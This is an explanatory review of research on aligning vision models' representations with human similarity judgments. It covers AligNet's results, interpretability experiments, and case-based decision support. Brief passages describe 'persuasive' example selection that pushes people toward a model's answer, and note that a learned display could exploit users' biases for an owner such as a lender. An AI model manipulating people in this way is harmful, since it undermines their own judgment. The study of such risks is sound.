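Every AligNet model scored above the human figure on coarse-grained triplets. The paper scores the models against the majority answer, while the human figure measures individuals, so the higher scores don't mean that the models understand human similarity judgments better than humans do. A teacher fitted to the pooled choices of thousands of people is well suited to predicting a majority, but even the best AligNet model disagrees with the majority on nearly a third of these triplets.

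Fine-grained agreement improved less. DINOv1, the best model before training, scored 62.9% both before and after. This is to be expected, since most of the method's human data are comparisons between very different objects.

The uncertainty of AligNet models also matched people's hesitation more closely. The team measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly its similarities divided the probability among the three answers, and compared it with people's response times. For coarse-grained triplets, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before alignment and between 0.48 and 0.51 after. The training data did not include response times, although the teacher model had learned from estimates of how much people disagree. Users might find it easier to judge when to trust a system that is uncertain about the same cases as people are, but the experiment did not test this.

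Other researchers have since examined nine AligNet models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reports that alignment made the representations of eight of them more like those of other vision models. The AligNet models also predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, better than their original versions. The average correlation rose from 0.352 to 0.404.

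### Accuracy and robustness

Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the models one labelled example of each class and asked them to classify new images. Alignment improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds was 2.7 times as high as before. Sundaram and colleagues found a drop for the same model family and the same kind of image, but they used a different set of human judgments, and their classifier learned from many examples per breed. A classifier with many examples can find the boundary between two breeds even in a badly organised space, while one with a single example depends much more on whether similar animals are already close together.

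AligNet models were also more robust when test images differed from the training images. All of them improved on four benchmarks that test classifiers on subgroups absent from the training photographs, such as new breeds of dog. They improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that people recognise but models often get wrong. Some of these gains may come from the teacher's strength as a vision model rather than from the human judgments it learned.

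Earlier evidence for such benefits, including the U-shaped pattern in learning from few examples, came from comparing finished models. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) used more than 425,000 human similarity judgments to measure alignment, and found a similar pattern in robustness. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned models averaged 59.9% accuracy on ImageNet-A, the five least aligned averaged 30.9%, and five with near-average alignment averaged 10.3%. The U shape helped explain why previous studies had disagreed about whether alignment is useful, since a study's answer could depend on which part of the U its models came from.

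But the 491 models differed in many ways besides alignment. Models of the same design often clustered together. One family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so some of the U shape may reflect differences between designs. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from one example, and less for handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used to measure alignment. The training experiments are a better test of cause and effect because they compare a model with an altered version of itself. They mostly found improvements, with exceptions depending on the task and the judgments used.

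### Human-like geometry without similarity judgments

Some newer methods make representations more human-like without training on people's similarity judgments. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) suggest that human representations have their structure because people constantly have to learn new tasks from a few examples. To test this, they trained a network on thousands of small tasks, such as working out from feedback that the right answer is "small animals" or "things made of fabric". They based each task on one feature from the model CLIP. They extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

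The network learned a linear transformation of the image models' representations, while the models stayed fixed. For all four models, the transformed representations predicted people's choices on THINGS better than the originals did. They also did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on Levels. A control network trained on the same tasks, but without having to infer which task it was given, usually did worse. Tasks based on textures and object parts also helped less than tasks based on broader concepts.

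This suggests that the demands of learning can make a representation more human-like. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) also attributes human-like representations to the training objective. People's concepts still entered the experiment by Demircan and colleagues indirectly, because CLIP had learned from captions people wrote.

### From better agreement to better understanding

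The first step of the four-step argument, that training can make a model's geometry agree with people's judgments, holds for photographs of everyday objects. The evidence is stronger for broad relations between categories than for differences within a category, which matter more to a doctor comparing two lesions or a shopper comparing two shirts. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their models do not account for how context changes similarity, and that people's representations may differ between individuals and cultures. Newer work, such as *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, addresses the first limitation.

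These experiments measured agreement with human choices, accuracy and robustness, but none tested whether people understood an aligned model better. The AligNet paper presents interpretability as a possible future benefit of its method. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes the effect of alignment on visual features as still unclear.

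## Are the features of human-aligned vision models easier for people to interpret?

Researchers who train models on human similarity judgments have often treated better prediction of those judgments as a sign that people will understand the models better. Julien Colin, Nuria Oliver and Thomas Serre tested this with people in *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* and found that fine-tuning one vision model on human judgments made its features much easier to recognise but made the model somewhat less accurate. In a larger comparison of six models, however, the models that agreed best with people about small visual differences were not the most interpretable. Both studies measured how well people understand single features, not how well they understand the way a model combines features into a decision.

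### Pointing at a feature

The first experiment compared three models: the original DINOv2, a version of DINOv2 fine-tuned on the NIGHTS judgments, and DINOv3, a successor whose training encourages features that respond to small parts of an image.

Because a single number in a representation often responds to several unrelated things, the experimenters trained a sparse autoencoder for each model to rewrite the 768 numbers for each image patch as 7,680 features. They also trained a simple classifier on top of each model and used it to find the three features that contributed most to the prediction for each of 559 ImageNet photographs. This gave 1,677 trials per model.

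In each trial, participants learned about one feature from images alone. They saw a computer-generated picture and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, with a heatmap of each photograph showing where the feature responds. They then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. For example, if the heatmaps highlight dogs' ears, someone who has understood the feature will click on an ear, while someone who mistakes it for a dog detector may click on the body.

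The experimenters scored each click against the feature's heatmap for the new photograph. They could have used the clicked pixel's rank among all pixels, but that would make features hard to compare, because some respond to one small spot and others to half the image. They adjusted for this by fixing the score at 0.5 for a pixel with the heatmap's average value. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and *m* the share with a value no higher than the average. The score is

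0.5 · p / m  if p is below m

0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m)  otherwise

Two invented features show the effect. In both cases the participant clicks on a pixel that ranks above 90% of the image:

| Feature responds to | m | Score for this click | Average score for random clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small spot | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| A large area | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.5 is what someone gets for clicking on a point of average activation, though Colin, Oliver and Serre call it the chance level. Someone who clicks at random scores below 0.5 on a feature confined to a small spot, so the rule is stricter for such features.

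They recruited 162 people and analysed the answers of the 119 who passed practice and attention checks and took a normal amount of time. These are the results, with scores multiplied by 100:

| Model | Agreement with people on NIGHTS | Median click score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2 | 84% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1 | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.5% | 86.8 | 77% |

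The fine-tuned version of DINOv2 scored reliably higher than both DINOv3 and the original DINOv2, while the difference between those two could be due to chance. Because the two versions of DINOv2 started from the same network, comparing them gives the strongest available evidence that alignment can make features easier to interpret.

The fine-tuned features also seemed to respond to smaller regions and depend less on the surrounding scene, even compared with DINOv3, and the pictures generated to activate them looked less rich. The experimenters judged this from examples and did not measure it. They suggest that these differences explain the seven-point loss in ImageNet accuracy, which is consistent with the drop in classification that Sundaram and colleagues found after the same kind of training. A feature for a beak is easier to point to than one for a wading bird among reeds, but the reeds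 may help a classifier tell two species apart. Part of the gain in interpretability may therefore arise because the model represents less information.

The experiment covered one family of models and one kind of alignment. It also defined understanding as the ability to find a feature, and a person might find one reliably without being able to say what it is.

### Why earlier tests could mislead

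Before the clicking task, researchers usually tested features with a multiple-choice task that Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021. A participant saw some images that activate a feature strongly and some that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues used this task to test 80 features from each of nine models and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more interpretable.

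Colin and colleagues point out that people can solve this task by elimination. Suppose the weakly activating images and one of the two new images show corn. A participant can work out that the feature is not a corn detector and choose the other image without knowing what the feature does respond to.

To measure how much this shortcut helps, the researchers repeated the task with two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the feature. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, so the shortcut helped more with ResNet-50.

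Zimmermann's team had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. That conclusion depends on correcting by subtraction. ResNet-50 also had less room to improve, with 40 points between its baseline and a perfect score, compared with about 46 for ViT-B/32. Both models cover about 57% of that distance, so they are equal by this measure. With either correction, the original three-point gap is weak evidence of which model people understand better. The clicking task avoids the problem because it offers no wrong answer to eliminate.

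### Six models and two tasks

The larger study applied the clicking task to six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, trained on very large datasets for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people and analysed some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks.

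They also added a second task, in which people saw the same hints but wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. These descriptions have no answer key, so the team scored them in two ways. Plausibility is how well a description fits the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responds most. A separate CLIP model turns the description and crops of those parts into lists of numbers, and the score is their average cosine similarity. Descriptions matched with the wrong feature score about 0.19. Using crops favors precise descriptions. For one feature, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29 and "stingray" only 0.26, although the two tied when compared with whole photographs. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a model that compares sentences.

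*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports the alignment scores in the last two columns below and the clicking results from 228 participants.

| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | THINGS | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 47.5% | 85.2% |
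| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 50.6% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 41.9% | 86.8% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 43.3% | 87.8% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 50.7% | 83.5% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 40.8% | 85.1% |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of about the same size, on all three measures of interpretability. The researchers suggest that foundation models may develop features that work well but that people can't easily understand. The study's design may also favour the two supervised models, because they learned to sort photographs into named categories and the experimenters picked the features that mattered most for doing this with ImageNet photographs.

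The sparse autoencoders add some uncertainty because they only approximate each model. They captured between 71% and 90% of the variation in the models' activations. When the team trained a second autoencoder for each model, between 50% and 84% of the original features reappeared. These limitations probably did not produce the main result, since using only the features that reappeared changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points and left both supervised models ahead.

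### What went along with interpretability

The researchers then correlated the three scores with other properties of the six models. One was locality, or how much a feature's activation concentrates in a small part of the image. They also measured agreement with human similarity judgments and the overlap between the image regions a model relies on and those people attend to.

| Property of the model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement |
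|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse-grained alignment (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse-grained alignment (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine-grained alignment (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine-grained alignment (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Use of the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
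| Accuracy at outlining objects and surfaces | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |

Only the correlations in the first two rows are statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that features are easier to interpret when they are local and when the model sorts things into the same broad categories as people do. In their example, a model that groups a buffalo with a spider rather than with grass is more likely to have features that a person can recognise. In their view, close agreement with people about small visual details does not help.

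However, each of these correlations is based on only six points, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation of 0.84 between THINGS and the click score is just above that (p = 0.036). The paper presents it as a rank correlation, but 0.84 is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the published scores. The rank correlation is 0.77, and if the two scores were unrelated, a rank correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur about 10% of the time.

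The researchers also tested eleven properties for correlations with three scores, making 33 tests. If none of the relationships were real, about two would be significant by chance. They found seven, which is more than chance would usually give, but the seven aren't independent because the three scores rise and fall together. Only the link between locality and plausibility would remain significant after a strict correction for 33 tests.

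The same small sample makes the findings of no relationship uncertain. Colin and colleagues describe interpretability and task performance as "largely orthogonal" (unrelated). But all six correlations between interpretability and accuracy at classification or outlining are negative, and one reaches −0.77. The data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong tendency for more capable models to be harder to interpret. On a third task, deciding which parts of an image belong to the same object, the correlations were close to zero.

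### Why fine-tuning on NIGHTS might still help

Training on fine-grained judgments made DINOv2 easier to interpret, but fine-grained alignment did not predict interpretability across the six models. These findings can both be true because the six models hardly differ in fine-grained alignment. Their NIGHTS scores span only 4.3 points, from 83.5% to 87.8%. Fine-tuning raised DINOv2's score by 8.7 points, twice that range, to a level far above any of the six. Comparing the six models can't show the effect of such a large increase. They also differ in their training data and objectives, which could easily hide a small effect.

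That removes the contradiction but does not explain why fine-tuning worked. Locality is a good candidate, because the fine-tuned features looked more local than those of either comparison model, and locality had the strongest correlations in the larger study. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, also fits this pattern. Its click score in the larger study was almost nine points higher than DINOv2's, though the two models classify ImageNet photographs about equally accurately.

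If locality is the explanation, the human judgments may have helped only indirectly. Training on NIGHTS would have made the features more local and therefore easier for people to recognise, whether or not the model's geometry had become more human-like. Another training method that made features local could then work just as well without human judgments.

The evidence for locality has gaps of its own. To measure it, Colin and colleagues used a formula that gives 0 when a heatmap is uniform and 1 when all the activation is in a single pixel:

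(√n − sum of values / √(sum of squared values)) / (√n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of pixels. For a four-pixel image in which two pixels are equally active and two are blank, the result is 0.59, whether the active pixels touch or are in opposite corners. The formula measures how few pixels are active, but not whether they form one patch. As a rough check on grouping, the researchers measured how well the heatmaps compress, since a few solid patches take less space to store than scattered dots. Compressibility was significantly related only to agreement between people's descriptions.

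The measures also overlap. The locality and click scores both come from heatmaps made by the same method, so a quirk of that method could affect both. When the researchers scored the clicks with heatmaps from a different method, the models kept roughly the same order. Plausibility also depends on the heatmaps, which determine where to crop the photographs, but the supervised models still scored higher when the team used whole photographs. Agreement between descriptions is scored without heatmaps, and it has the weakest correlation with locality (0.82, p = 0.048). The scoring rule for clicks puts local features at a disadvantage, so it does not explain the correlation between locality and click scores.

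The most important gap is that nobody has reported a locality score for the fine-tuned DINOv2. Its coarse-grained alignment is also unreported, so NIGHTS training may have improved the model's broad categories as well. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and coarse-grained alignment may rise together across their six models, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. They recommend training on human odd-one-out judgments to make models more interpretable. AligNet does roughly this, but neither study tested an AligNet model.

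### Confidence without understanding

The confidence ratings showed that people can feel they understand a model when they don't. DINOv2 received the highest average rating, 3.68 out of 5, but participants often pointed to the wrong place, giving it the lowest click score. Their descriptions of its features also agreed with each other the least and were the second least plausible.

The differences in confidence were small. All six averages lie between 3.38 and 3.68, and ViT-B, the most interpretable model by most measures, was only just behind DINOv2. The safest conclusion is that people's confidence did not fall when their understanding did. This matters because researchers have used DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations, and because the second step of the argument for human-aligned representations is that people will recognise a model's features. A doctor who looks at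 a feature's top images and thinks "irregular border" may be wrong about what the feature detects, and asking the doctor whether the explanation was clear would not reveal the mistake.

### Do people and models share nameable dimensions?

Other research starts from the geometry of a representation and looks for a small set of dimensions that would produce it. If a model had the same dimensions as people, those dimensions would already have names.

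In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Florian Mahner and colleagues used VGG-16, an older image classifier, to generate 20 million choices in the odd-one-out task from its representations of 24,102 pictures. They then fitted one set of dimensions to these choices and another to the human choices in THINGS, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

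Two raters looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension, without knowing which dimensions came from the network. They found that people's dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as being food, while many of the network's were about appearance, such as being round or green, or mixed meaning and appearance. Four other networks had a similar bias towards appearance, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captions.

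The network's dimensions were only slightly harder to interpret. Raters could not tell whether six of the network's 70 dimensions and five of the 68 human ones were about meaning or appearance. Dimensions they judged uninterpretable accounted for 8.0% of the network's embedding and 3.8% of the human one. So people can name most of the dimensions of an ordinary classifier that has had no alignment training.

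A name that seems to fit a dimension can still be misleading. Mahner's team first checked the network's dimensions with standard tools, drawing heatmaps, generating pictures that scored very high on a dimension, and changing the colour, shape or background of photographs. The results largely agreed with the names people had given. The team then compared each dimension with its closest human counterpart. The best pairs had a correlation of about 0.80, and many were much less similar. Someone who had seen only the top pictures for one of the network's dimensions would have called it "animal", but some animals had very low values on it, and cages and mesh had high values.

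The team also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network picked the same odd one out for different reasons, with people relying more on meaning and the network more on appearance.

The dimensions also depend on the method of analysis. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a general way to extract dimensions from any table of similarities. The method gives each item a list of non-negative numbers, one per dimension, and adjusts the numbers so that the dot product of two items' lists is as close as possible to their measured similarity. If a lion has 0.9 and a dog 0.8 on one dimension, and they share no others, their predicted similarity is 0.72.

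Distances alone don't determine the coordinates, because rotating the axes leaves distances unchanged. Requiring the coordinates to be non-negative narrows the choices, since most rotations would make some entries negative. The resulting dimensions still describe the geometry rather than the network's internal workings, and the network may not have a separate component for any of them.

Applied to the THINGS judgments, the method found 35 dimensions, about half as many as the 66 in the map published with the data. The 35 dimensions predicted new human choices almost as accurately, covering 89% of the distance from chance to the noise ceiling. Since two quite different lists of concepts describe the same judgments almost equally well, neither can be assumed to be the list people have in their heads. Mahner and colleagues also warn that if an analysis uses too many dimensions, the extra ones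 may seem meaningful even though they only fit noise. They judged the 35 dimensions interpretable by looking at them, not by running a test like the clicking task.

The broadest evidence that human-like structure tends to be interpretable comes from *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which covers 162 models. The researchers extracted 50 dimensions from each model and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. For each of 1,059 of these dimensions, online raters judged whether the top 64 images shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither. They answered "neither" for 78% of the dimensions most specific to one model, but for only 4% of those that recurred most widely.

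The recurring dimensions were also closer to human judgment. When the researchers split each model's dimensions in half, the half that recurred more matched people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. But the dimensions specific to one model contributed just as much to its geometry, meaning which images it treats as alike, so a person who understood only the recognisable dimensions would miss a large part of it.

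AligNet training usually made a model's dimensions recur more, so it may also have made them easier to interpret. This hasn't been tested, because the raters labelled dimensions only from the 162 original models.

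## Do people decide better when shown cases chosen by a human-aligned model?

Someone reading a chest X-ray may learn more from a similar X-ray with a known diagnosis than from a probability. Case-based decision support provides such examples by retrieving past cases that are close to the new one in a model's representation. The third step of the argument for human-aligned representations is the prediction that people will decide better if cases that are close in the representation also look similar to them.

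*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of this question so far. People who saw cases chosen by its human-aligned model were far more accurate than those who saw cases chosen by an ordinary classifier. It is less clear that the improvement came from the model agreeing more closely with people about which cases are similar. The model alone was still more accurate than the people it helped.

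### One model for labels and examples

An accurate classifier can be a poor source of examples. It is trained to separate butterflies from moths, but not necessarily to place photographs that look alike close together in its representation. One workaround would be to take labels from the classifier and examples from a second model trained only on human similarity judgments. Liu and colleagues argue that this would be persuasion rather than justification, because the examples would come from a representation that played no part in the prediction.

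For example, if the classifier labeled a skin lesion malignant because of a ruler in the photograph, the second model could still find a similar-looking malignant lesion. The doctor would take the resemblance as support for the label, even though the classifier hadn't based it on the lesion's appearance.

The team therefore trained one network on labels and human judgments together, by making this sum as small as possible:

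λ · Σ [ −log p(y | x) ] + (1 − λ) · Σ max(0, d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1)

The first part covers labelled images, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct label *y* of image *x*. The second part works like DreamSim's triplet loss, but with a required gap of 1. It uses triplets in which a person judged image *a* to be closer to a reference *r* than image *b* is, and *d* is the distance between two representations. λ balances the two parts. The model is an ordinary classifier when λ is 1 and learns only similarity when λ is 0. The team used 0.5.

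For example, if the model labels a photograph of a tiger moth "moth" with 90% probability, the label loss is 0.11. If the model places a second tiger moth at distance 2.0 from the first and a peacock butterfly, which a person judged less similar, at 2.4, the triplet loss is 0.6. The sum includes half of each loss, so together they add about 0.35.

Sharing a representation makes the retrieved case more relevant to the label, but doesn't make the case a faithful explanation of it. The readout computes the label from the new image without using the retrieved case, so it could still rely on the ruler.

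### Neutral and persuasive support

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing cases. One, neutral support, shows the nearest case from each class and leaves the decision to the person. For a skin lesion, it would show the most similar benign lesion and the most similar malignant one.

Persuasive support shows the nearest case from the class the model predicts and the farthest case from the other class. If the model predicts "benign", the doctor sees a benign lesion that looks much like the patient's and a malignant one that looks very different. The team used this method only to evaluate the representations, and advises against using it in practice because it pushes people towards the model's answer.

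In the experiments, people decided whether photographs showed butterflies or moths, and whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia. Online workers without medical training first made 4,000 triplet judgments for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. Other workers then classified new images with two example cases beside each, without seeing the model's prediction. The table shows how often they were right; guessing would give 50%.

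| Example cases | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random case from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Neutral, ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Neutral, aligned model | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive, ordinary classifier | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive, aligned model | 97.8% | 90.0% |

Under neutral support, people were more accurate with the aligned model's cases than with the ordinary classifier's, by about 35 percentage points for insects and 15 for X-rays. The ordinary classifier's cases were worse than random ones for insects and no better for X-rays, even though the classifier itself was right about 97% of the time on both tasks. A representation that is excellent for classification can therefore still be useless for finding examples that help people decide.

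No group classified the images without examples, so the experiment does not show how much the aligned cases helped compared with no help. The random cases are the nearest substitute, and the gains over them were about 18 and 13 points.

### Why did the aligned cases help so much?

People saw little difference when they compared the two models' matches directly, which weakens the natural explanation that the aligned model found closer ones. The team showed people a test image with one case from each model, both from the predicted class, and asked which case was more similar to the image. People chose the aligned model's case 53% of the time for insects, a barely significant preference, and 52% of the time for X-rays, which could easily be chance.

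If the two models' cases from the correct class were about equally good, the improvement must have come mainly from the cases from the wrong class. A participant who picks the case that looks more like the test image will choose incorrectly when that case is from the wrong class. In that case, the ordinary classifier's cases from the wrong class must have looked more like the test image than the aligned model's did.

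The only evidence on this points the other way. Before the experiment with people, Liu and colleagues tested the insect task on a simulated user, a model trained only on similarity judgments. For 39 of the 40 test images, it rated the aligned model's case from the other class as closer to the test image than the ordinary classifier's, which should make the choice harder. The simulated user scored 87.5% with either model's cases, so it predicted no difference where real people's scores differed by 35 points. It may be a poor guide, since it had matched people's similarity judgments on only about three quarters of held-out triplets.

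Another possibility is that the aligned model was better at finding examples of the right species. Each class contained two species, and a tiger moth is much easier to match with another tiger moth than with a different kind of moth. Suppose participants were always right when the example from the correct class showed the same species, and guessed otherwise. With random examples, they would score about 75%, close to the 77.5% they actually scored. To produce the other two scores, the aligned model would have to find the same species about 91% of the time and the ordinary classifier only 21%. At those rates, people should have preferred the aligned model's examples in roughly 85% of direct comparisons, but they preferred them in 53%.

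The 15-point rise in accuracy with the retrieved X-ray cases is also hard to explain, because none of the aligned models was much better than the ordinary classifier at predicting people's similarity judgments. With the longer of two representation sizes, the ordinary classifier matched people's judgments on 58.8% of held-out triplets, and the aligned versions matched them on 60.2% and 56.1%.

Liu and colleagues also tested a filter that removes triplets in which a person judged an image from the wrong class to be closer than one from the right class. For the insect experiment, they chose a model trained on filtered triplets, which left out about 16% of the judgments. This model also represented each image with 50 numbers, while the ordinary classifier used 512, so the human data wasn't the only difference between the two models.

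Experiments on invented insects show how much the filter can matter. Head and body size determined the species, while tail length and texture were irrelevant. A simulated person judged similarity by a weighted mixture of all four features and then used the retrieved cases to classify new insects. These are the results for a simulated person who gave little weight to one of the two useful features:

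| Triplets used in training | Accuracy with neutral support |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 89.7% |
| Derived from class labels | 72.3% |
| All of the simulated person's judgments | 88.0% |
| Judgments consistent with the labels | 94.9% |
| Judgments between two candidates of the same class | 96.0% |

The row on label-derived triplets tests whether the filtered judgments are just class labels in another form. Triplets made from the labels alone reduced accuracy, but the team suggests that they caused overfitting, so this result may reflect poor training more than the value of labels. The last row is stronger evidence that the judgments are more than labels, because judgments between two candidates of the same class helped as much as the filtered ones, even though they contain no information about which class is right.

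The simulated person's views of similarity ranged from completely misleading to fully suited to the task. In five of six settings, training on all the judgments without filtering them made the retrieved cases less useful than the ordinary classifier's. If people attend to the wrong features, a model that learns their sense of similarity will retrieve cases that lead them to wrong answers.

The experiment with real people therefore shows that combined training can produce much better examples, but it is weaker evidence that more human-like geometry made them better. The training may have changed the examples in another way, such as by favouring typical members of each class. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes a method that deliberately chooses examples that represent the predicted class, rather than the nearest ones. In a test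 on 50 correctly and 50 incorrectly classified images, its examples were closer to the centre of the predicted class.

### When the model is wrong

Persuasive support produced the highest accuracy in both of Liu's tasks. In the insect task, participants given this support were right 97.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the model (97.5%). This suggests that their accuracy was high because the examples conveyed the model's answer without stating it, and the model was nearly always right.

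When the model is wrong, the same method shows a close match from the wrong class and a very poor match from the right one. Suppose a system diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, and its examples lead doctors to its answer 95% of the time, whether or not it is right. If there are only two possible diagnoses, the doctors will diagnose 77% of patients correctly (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05). Doctors who would have diagnosed 85% correctly on their own would do worse with the system. The insect experiment could hardly have detected this harm, because the model misclassified only one of the 40 test images.

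People over-rely on a system when they follow it even though it is wrong or their own judgment is better. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues studied this in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), in which 302 people, most of them dermatologists, diagnosed photographs of skin lesions. The system showed a probability for each of seven diagnoses. In one test, the experimenters altered these probabilities so that a wrong diagnosis had the highest one. Good advice had raised the raters' accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, while the altered advice lowered it by 6.3. Raters at every level of experience, including experts, did worse with the altered advice.

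Neutral support should carry less of this risk because the choice of cases does not depend on the prediction, but it still limits what the person sees. Liu and colleagues point out that two nearby cases may misrepresent the whole collection, and that cases near the boundary between classes may look too alike to help.

### Training for decisions instead of similarity

If the aim is better decisions, a model can learn from the decisions themselves. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, trained models to display information in whatever way led people to the right answer. Their method looks for settings θ that minimise

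Σ loss( y, h(φ_θ(x)) )

Here *x* is a case and *y* its true outcome, φ_θ turns the case into a representation that a person sees as a picture, and *h* is the decision the person makes from it. Nobody can write down *h* as a formula, so the method trains a second network to imitate it:

1. People make decisions using the current pictures.
2. The second network learns to predict these decisions.
3. The first network changes the pictures so that the predicted decisions improve.
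4. The process starts again with the new pictures.

In the simplest experiment, 12 computer science students looked at clouds of points that formed an X or an O when seen from the right angle. The system never gave them the answers, but their average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth as it learned which angle to show. People could not make sense of a view that let a machine classify every cloud correctly, which fits Liu's finding that an accurate representation need not be usable.

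A second experiment used real loan records. Online workers saw each applicant's data along with the face of an assistant, whose expression the system had learned to adjust. People were right 57.5% of the time without the face and 69% with it, nearly as often as people who saw a predicted probability. Accuracy fell when the experimenters shuffled the faces among applicants with the same predicted answer, so the faces conveyed more than "approve" or "deny".

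The third experiment shows how a less accurate model could give better support. Simulated doctors judged the risk of emergency patients. They knew how long each patient had waited before coming to hospital, but the system lacked this information and could only estimate it roughly from race and income. An ordinary model used both and was 89% accurate alone. The simulated doctors tended to leave out their own knowledge when the model gave weight to race or income, so together they reached only 89.4%. Hilgard and colleagues instead trained the model to allow for how the doctors would use it. It could then leave out race and income, and the doctors, who now added the waiting time, were right every time. Real doctors may not follow such a simple rule, and real risk isn't an exact sum of a few known factors.

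This approach trains the model directly to improve people's decisions and doesn't need human-like geometry, but it offers less insight into the model. The training rewards any display that leads to the right decision, including one that works by persuasion. Hilgard and colleagues also warn that such a system has to learn about its users' biases, and that its owner's goals may conflict with the users' goals. A lender, for example, could use the same technique to train a system to get approval for loans that benefit the lender.

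### People with help and the model alone

People can make better decisions with a model's support and still be less accurate than the model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

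Who was better to begin with made a large difference. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance compared with the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. One set of experiments in their analysis found both patterns using the same design, and the studies of lesions, loans and X-rays fit the second:

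| Task | People with no advice | People with support | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Skin lesions, with AI probabilities | 63.6% | 77.0% | 80.3% |
| Loans, with learned faces | 57.5% | 69% | 73% |
| Chest X-rays, with aligned cases | 65.9% (random cases) | 79.1% | about 97% |

The gap is widest for the X-rays. If only accuracy mattered, the best use of Liu's model would be to use its predictions directly. Case-based support makes more sense where the law or ethics requires a human decision, or where the person has information the model lacks. The laypeople in the experiment had no such information, but a doctor who has examined the patient often would.

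In the pooled results, explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. The results covered many kinds of explanation, most of them unrelated to aligned representations, so better examples might still help. But it isn't safe to assume that an explanation people find natural will improve their decisions.

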